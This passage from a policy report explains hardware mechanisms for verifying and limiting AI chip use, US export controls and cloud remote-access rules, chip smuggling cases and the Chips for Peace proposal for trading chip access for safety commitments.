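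Network taps between the chips could provide a check on what an operator declares about its cluster's work. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a verifier could compare that traffic with the declared work. The strongest versions of this check need redesigned hardware, and researchers still have to develop a reliable way to show from the traffic that the cluster ran only what its operator declared.

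## Chips that measure or limit their own use

Engineers could also build measurement into the chip, so inspectors wouldn't have to infer its activity from power meters and network taps. Some designs would only record how an owner used the chip, while others would stop it from working unless the owner had permission.

### Turning counters into meters

An H100's built-in counters already record its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips. They could serve as a meter if a protected part of the chip read them and signed each reading. A regulator could then add up the signed readings from a whole cluster to get its total compute without relying on the developer's word.

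*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what each counter would show. Traffic between chips suggests that a job is spread over many of them, memory traffic reflects the amount of weights and data, and clock cycles show how long the chip was active. Collecting several measures would make tampering harder, because an owner who altered one would have to keep the others consistent with it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) adds that a limit has to use a unit the hardware can count, such as operations or running time.

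The counters are the weak point because manufacturers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, Samar Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the easiest for a hostile owner to defeat. They would suit a national regulator that deals with cooperative cloud companies.

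### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

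Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 2 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's top speed, it lasts:

10¹⁵ / (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

The table follows a chip that runs without interruption, starting with licence number 42.

| Day | What happens | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the serial number, records that it has used licence 42, and starts work | 10¹⁵ |
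| 3 | The chip is working normally | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | The regulator approves a renewal, and the owner loads licence 43 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5.8 | The allowance reaches zero, and the chip checks licence 43 and carries on | 10¹⁵ |
| 11.6 | The allowance reaches zero again, but the regulator has refused licence 44, so the chip reports an error and stops computing | 0 |

The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one the chip recorded, so the owner can't use a licence twice. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence files into the building. The design relies on licences expiring because the owner of a smuggled chip could block a stop signal.

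A refusal to issue more licences therefore takes effect only when the current allowance runs out. An owner who had saved ten licences for each chip could keep using the chips for another 58 days. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences.

With shorter licences, a refusal would take effect sooner, but the chip must record each licence in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and it may have only tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. A chip used continuously for five years would need about 315 licences of the length in the example. If each licence used up one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover the same period. Switching the chip off also cancels the rest of the current allowance, so an honest owner whose power failed on day three of the example licence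 would lose nearly half of it.

Ansari describes a milder version from the research organisation RAND, which would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. Intel's On Demand service already does something similar for commercial reasons, unlocking extra functions of a processor when the customer pays for them.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that the firmware could be ready within a year and would also work on chips already sold, if the manufacturer cooperated. Its main weakness is vulnerability to physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a precisely timed change in voltage can make some chips accept altered firmware. Doing this to thousands of chips would be slow and unreliable. A flaw in an official firmware version would be much more useful to an attacker, because it could be exploited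 on every chip that hadn't yet moved permanently to a newer version.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of independent checks across each chip. Each check is a tiny circuit, or "security block", that controls something essential, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. It works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
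2. The authority signs that number and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block lets through.
5. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

An old licence doesn't work because it is tied to an old random number. The block contains only a public key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret.

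Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of disabling all 10,000 is:

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, or about one chip in 22,000.

That holds only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A design flaw would affect all the blocks at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against electrical attacks, but blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of the chip.

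The random numbers are harder to deal with. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each sending a 16-byte number, would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and nobody can tell random numbers from encrypted secrets by looking at them. A data centre that lets almost no data out might not accept this. The blocks also have to be part of the chip's original design, so they can't help with chips already in use.

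### A second processor that checks the first

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose adding a second, simpler processor to each AI chip or group of chips. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a sealed enclosure protects both. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required instructions to pass through the second processor before the AI chip could load them.

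The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip and signs "receipts" for the work done. Processors on different chips can combine their receipts into a broader claim, for example that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. The firmware can also enforce a rule by blocking any operation that would take a training run over a limit. The design is "flexible" because authorised parties can change the rules later.

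When chips share work, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The true figure is 3,000, because B's total already includes A's work. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a cluster of a million chips, this list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

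A developer could also cheat by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for large data sets, or that the processor hold back unexplained data for months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who split a 10²⁷ FLOP run into ten stages would spend more than two years waiting.

No device of this kind can detect a user's intent. A guarantee processor, for example, could record that a model had searched a program for security flaws, but not whether the user meant to fix or exploit them.

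### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A FlexHEG is only as trustworthy as its enclosure, which is difficult to build. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through to cool it without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. Petrie and Aarne can't estimate the cost per chip of breaking into the best enclosures now available, but they think governments could probably do it.

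No known enclosure is completely tamper-proof. A tamper-evident enclosure has seals or cameras that show whether someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately. For example, when a fine wire mesh detects a drill, a circuit erases the secret keys or destroys the chip.

Tamper evidence is enough for verification, because a state that wants to look compliant can't let inspectors find thousands of broken seals. Enforcement requires more, because a state that has openly abandoned an agreement doesn't care about broken seals. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the rule limiting its use.

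Ansari argues for the tamper-evident standard, which resembles how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. A well-equipped laboratory can alter the circuits of one chip, but altering thousands would cost too much even for most governments. The greater danger is that a government hides a back door in the design or at the factory, since this would affect a whole production run and leave every seal intact. Inspectors could find it only by taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with the published design.

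Automatic destruction would also cause honest owners to lose chips to false alarms. If each enclosure wrongly triggered once in a hundred years, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, worth $34 million at the H100's original price.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

A rule could let small groups of chips work freely but prevent their owner from joining them into a large cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", each chip can connect at high speed only with the other chips in its group. With an "adjustable cap", chips check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of connections.

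*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow connection to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second for users, at 4 bytes per token, the group has to send out about 1 megabyte a second. To train a model jointly with other groups, the group would have to exchange gradients. For a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, a full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send once at 1 megabyte a second.

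A looser limit would achieve much less. Ansari discusses a proposal to cap connections outside the group at 1 gigabyte a second, which originated in a US Commerce Department request for comments. The same exchange would then take 200 seconds. That would severely slow ordinary synchronous training, but the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 across several continents synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the exchange would add about 9% to the training time.

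Attackers also wouldn't have to tamper with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could connect groups to each other. Fixed sets would create a different problem for honest owners, who need to replace broken chips without permission to add new ones.

### How ready these designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, some of them twice because they are ready for one use and not for another.

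| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Technically plausible, with no working prototype | On-chip metering, hardware off-switches, FlexHEGs, proof of training |
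| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Connection limits built into chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures |

The mechanisms a treaty would most need, including on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware, are among the least mature. Most of those that are ready either monitor computing or rely on ordinary administration, such as a cloud company closing an account. Ansari based these maturity ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings also depend on the opponent, since firmware licensing might deter a smuggler within a year but still be useless against a government laboratory.

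Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. A programme starting at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in FlexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unachievable for anything that needs a new chip.

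Adding equipment to existing servers would be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such FlexHEG in less than two years. Without this equipment, older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. Those chips would still matter after newer ones overtook them, because the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents could carry out about 200 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at the same time.

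### The dispute over remote control

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location checks on exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door.

Nvidia denied the allegation and, a few days later, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The company argued that building such features into chips would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. It did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as the function for wiping a lost phone. Nvidia's read-only Fleet Intelligence tool fits that description, except that Nvidia is now making it compulsory for some customers.

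Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret off-switch or one with a single key, but weaker against a published licensing system that buyers accept in return for chips they couldn't otherwise get. Even a published system would give the keyholder great power, though. With licences like Petrie's, a government could stop most of another country's licensed chips within six days just by withholding renewals. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, and one who stole it could issue unlimited licences.

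Countries that import chips are likely to resist built-in controls on their use. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors with the host government's consent and has no power to switch them off remotely.

One proposed answer is to divide the key among several governments. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, a thief has to steal *k* keys, but *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block a renewal by refusing to sign. With five governments:

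| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Governments needed to block a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Petrie and colleagues mention all three kinds of arrangement. Requiring every signature lets any one government shut down everyone's chips by withholding its own, although it sounds the safest. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which suggests a majority rule. A majority rule would still give little reassurance to a country whose rivals held most of the keys.

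Publishing the designs would make hidden controls easier to find. Petrie and Aarne would make the guarantee processor open-source and compare randomly chosen chips with the published plans. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and requiring two of them to agree before any action is taken. The self-destruct circuit would be separate from all three, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

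Petrie and colleagues also propose permanent rights for owners. A chip whose licence had expired could still work in a small cluster or run models the authorities had approved in advance. This would protect hospitals and universities from a political dispute, but nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the rules later.

The simplest answer is a device that reports what its chip has done and leaves governments to decide how to respond to a violation. It would only need to make tampering evident, and it would give no government a new way to stop another's computers. This approach looks far more acceptable for a treaty between rivals than a licence does.

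Update rules could still let someone switch off a device that is meant only to verify. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working if its owner failed to install a signed firmware update every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then disable the chip within three months by withholding the next one. To prevent this, a device that only verifies would have to keep running without updates, even if some owners left known security flaws unrepaired.

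## Export controls and rules for rented computing power

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain countries or users. The United States has applied them to sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, has revised its rules for AI chips repeatedly. In November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

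### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first controls covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence if it was very fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and based its main limit on total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more then needed a licence, including the A100, released in 2020.

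According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. The 2023 rules also covered countries that China could use as intermediaries. The law firm O'Melveny lists the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the places that still need American approval. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its total processing performance (TPP) was about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's, but its fast memory made it good at inference.

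The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers of countries: close allies could buy almost freely, China and other embargoed countries got nothing, and most of the world fell in between. A country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million by the end of 2027 under the standard allocation:

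790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the first export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, but the announcement left doubt about what they covered. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. A year after the announcement, BIS issued guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed licences since 2023, including for their subsidiaries in other countries. By then, nobody could say how many chips had been bought without licences. The guidance didn't make data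 centres stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

### What China can buy

By contrast, the US government loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 but agreed in July to allow them again. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much faster H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect five weeks later.

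The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just inside them. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence for such chips, but they now decide case by case if the seller meets conditions that include these:

- China and Macau together receive no more than half as many units of the product as customers in the United States.
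- The sale doesn't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the seller lists any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Chips and destination | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chips above either limit, such as Nvidia's Blackwell B200, to China | Licence required, refusal presumed |
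| H200, MI325X and slower controlled chips, shipped from the United States to users in China | Licence required, decided case by case |
| The same slower chips, sent to China from a third country | Licence required, refusal presumed |
| Controlled AI chips for a Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Licence required, refusal presumed |
| Controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for American-headquartered companies |
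| Controlled AI chips for a foreign data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required, decided case by case |
| Chips in an American data centre, rented to a Chinese company | No export licence required |

The 50% cap still allows large exports. If American customers had received a million H200s, half a million could go to China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilization half a million of them could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2026, in a month.

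US records show that the government has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That would be 879,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s, but only about 130,000 if all H20s. Approved chips may never arrive, since Beijing has at times told its companies not to buy them.

### The rule of November 2026

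For years, US export controls didn't cover rented computing power. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't import H100 chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

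Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It regulates the chips in a data centre instead of the rental service, which lets BIS use its existing powers over goods.

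"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758, or about 760 chips.

Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the same limit. At 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take more than six months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and over 50 years to perform 10²⁷. The limit allows ordinary business use and the training of small models, but a frontier developer would need a licence for any useful amount of capacity at one site.

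BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. An operator that rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites therefore has a total of 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the sites were separate, each would count for only 4.7 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

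The licence requirement also applies after the original sale. If a data centre in Norway initially served only European customers and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its owner or operator would need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Those that continue without a licence face restrictions on future chip exports, which is a serious threat to companies that need a new generation of hardware every year or two. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged.

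Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, provided the companies report on them and check their customers. This exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can run recommendation systems and develop language models. ByteDance, for example, does both, and its recommendation system is one of the world's largest. A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used, but not which of these purposes they were used for.

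A separate part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to five newly listed countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS listed them because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which host governments are likely to resent. Commerce can add more countries to the list and has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

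The rule also gives chip designers fewer ways to convince a factory that their products aren't AI chips. This matters because Huawei long relied on chips made by TSMC.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since chips that never leave the country aren't exports. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would bring remote access under export-control law and could close this large gap.

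### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A rule about customers' nationality works only if data centres know who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a system for this in their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must establish who really owns an account and report suspicious transactions. For computing, it would work roughly as follows:

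1. The government sets a threshold for the amount of computing that triggers the checks, and updates it as AI changes.
2. The provider verifies the identity and ownership of any customer above the threshold.
3. It keeps records and looks for signs of evasion.
4. It reports high-risk customers to the government, which can order it to restrict or end their access.

Egan and Heim consider this more precise than a ban on chip exports. A provider can cut off one customer in minutes without affecting the others, whereas a government can't recall a chip it has allowed someone to buy. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and others, proposes further duties for providers, including protecting developers' models from theft and verifying what customers do with large amounts of computing power.

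The Commerce Department proposed some of these duties in January 2024, in a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models. The department hadn't finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training. The November 2026 rule revives the checks in a different form. Data centres, factories and exporters must now investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

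A customer can still stay below the limit by dividing its work among data centres. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres, each would supply 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit. Together they would supply 14,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days. Slow connections between the sites would hamper pre-training but hardly affect inference or much of reinforcement learning.

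No single provider could detect this from its own records. Bank customers use the same trick when they split cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit, which is a crime under American law. A central office could detect split computing contracts by collecting reports on much smaller customers and adding them up. With a reporting threshold of 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, it would receive reports on all 20 contracts.

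It would also have to recognise that the 20 customers were one company. An expert quoted by Asia Times warns that Chinese ownership is much harder to prove than it sounds, because corporate structures can cross several countries whose governments don't have to help the US. He expects companies to respond by using more intermediaries and research partnerships. Checks by cloud providers would therefore work best against established companies, which have reputations to protect and need too much computing power to hide their use of it. These companies are also the most likely to train a frontier model.

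### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total so far at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at roughly a kilowatt each.

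Their best public evidence is trade data. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that went through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The data also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones.

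Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would equal about 500,000 H100s, or a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private model of the supply chain, which outsiders can't check. The claim that smuggling is worth billions of dollars a year looks well supported, but the 1.5-gigawatt total is much less certain.

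The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). US officials suspect it of passing chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In its public statement, the department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

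The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. He returned to the job within weeks. House Democrats have demanded records on whether officials halted the investigation. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) describes a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures, which suggests that other intermediaries may also be involved.

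However, much of the Chinese use of chips in South-East Asia was legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that Malaysian data centres serving Chinese AI companies were part of a system the US government had chosen. Evidence that Chinese developers used Nvidia chips abroad therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the law, and better policing wouldn't have stopped the legal use before November.

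Enforcement was weak. In 2025, BIS had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The inspection in Singapore came a year after the Megaspeed investigation began, which was long enough for a dealer to move many servers.

The threat of penalties seems to have had a faster effect than inspections. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). These reports cover only the first few weeks, when companies may be pausing business until their lawyers have read the rule.

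### Chinese chips and models

China's own chips don't yet come close to replacing Nvidia's. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped more than 22 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's manufacturers can't buy ASML's EUV machines, and the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

American officials may have underestimated Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter alone, which suggests a considerably higher total, though it made some of those chips from silicon it had stockpiled.

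The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. In a letter of 12 November 2026, a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI is six to nine months behind America's. Critics of the controls treat this as proof of failure, but a short delay is about what a large shortage of computing power would produce. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods bring a threefold yearly saving, the leader's advantage in compute over a developer that is *t* years behind is:

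(5 × 3)ᵗ = 15ᵗ

That gives an advantage of about 4 times for a delay of six months and about 8 times for nine months. With a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, the advantage would be between 5 and 13 times. The United States actually has about seven times as much AI compute as China. This is only a rough check, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and can train on the answers of American models, which lets them catch up with less compute.

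The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long tighter controls could delay Chinese developers. If their compute would otherwise grow as fast as the leaders', halving it would delay them by log 2 / log 15 years, or about three months. Cutting it to a tenth would delay them by about ten months. Even a one-year delay would require controls tight enough to cut their compute to a fifteenth.

### Buying time or building a rival

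Supporters of the controls accept that China will eventually make good chips, but they want to stay ahead until then. Leong reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers, now have more money than computing power to spend it on. This is the clearest sign that the controls have an effect, because a company in that position would buy more chips if it could. Supporters can also point out that the shortage affects much more than training, since a country with a seventh of the computing power can run far fewer AI agents even if its best model is nearly as good.

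Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales then pay for better chips and software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 for this reason. Nvidia's direct losses included a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and related orders after the April 2025 ban. Its overall loss is probably smaller than such figures suggest, because the supply of memory and packaging limited how many chips it could make, and other customers wanted them.

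If the opponents are right, selling more American chips should weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Institute for Security and Technology looked at the new sales policy in February 2026 and found no sign of this. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, and it has held back purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

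Both sides are probably right, but about different periods. For now, a shortage of machines and memory limits Huawei more than a shortage of customers, so extra demand can't increase its output much. Over five or ten years, guaranteed customers could help it a great deal. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but argues that badly designed ones harm American interests. Current policy is inconsistent, since the United States will consider selling a Chinese company H200s for use in Shanghai, where it can't easily supervise them, but by default refuses to sell them to the same company for use in Malaysia.

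The controls on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than any rules on finished chips. If Huawei increased its output tenfold, it would ship about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a quarter, still less than half of what Nvidia shipped in late 2025. How soon Huawei can reach that output depends largely on whether its suppliers can get the machines or learn to build them.

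## Chips for peace: access in return for safety commitments

A government that can withhold chips can also offer them to countries that accept safety rules. The best-known plan for such a bargain is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, named it after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech promising to promote civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe said in an interview, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), that most of the ideas were already in circulation and that he had mainly tried to put them together.

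### Three commitments

Each member state would promise to do three things:

1. Regulate frontier AI at home. The common standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as AI that helps someone engineer a pathogen or AI agents that people can't control. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Each country could regulate models without such capabilities as it liked.
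2. Share the benefits. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would pay for programmes to spread the gains, especially to poorer members.
3. Stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Members would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips, chipmaking machines, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

Safety rules make AI development slower and more expensive, so a country that adopted them would worry about losing developers to a country with looser ones. The export controls address that worry, because developers can't do much in a country without chips. The shared benefits compensate members that bear the costs of the rules but have no AI industry of their own. Without those benefits, the agreement would be little more than rich countries refusing to sell chips to everyone else. The safety rules also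 make sharing less risky, since members would share only systems that met the standards.

The United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia would form the core, because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the whole package. O'Keefe left open whether countries that aren't democracies should be allowed to join.

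### Standards, inspections and expulsion

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, works in a similar way.

The organisation's experts would check whether members comply, and members would review one another. Powerful members would also use their intelligence agencies, police and diplomats, as they already do in other fields. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes between bodies that certify whole countries and bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitor individual companies and sites. O'Keefe's organisation would do some of both, although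 he admits that nobody yet knows how to verify the rules without placing an unacceptable burden on members.

A member that broke the rules could face expulsion, which would cut it off from new frontier chips and software but leave it with the chips it already had. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a country that could match them on the day it left would have a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed to match them two years later. A country that rented all its computing power abroad could lose it within a day. Expulsion would therefore do the most immediate harm to the members least able to build dangerous AI.

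### Why a state would join

A simple inequality shows what the offer depends on. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from O'Keefe's essay. A state joins if:

*A* + *B* − *R* > *O*

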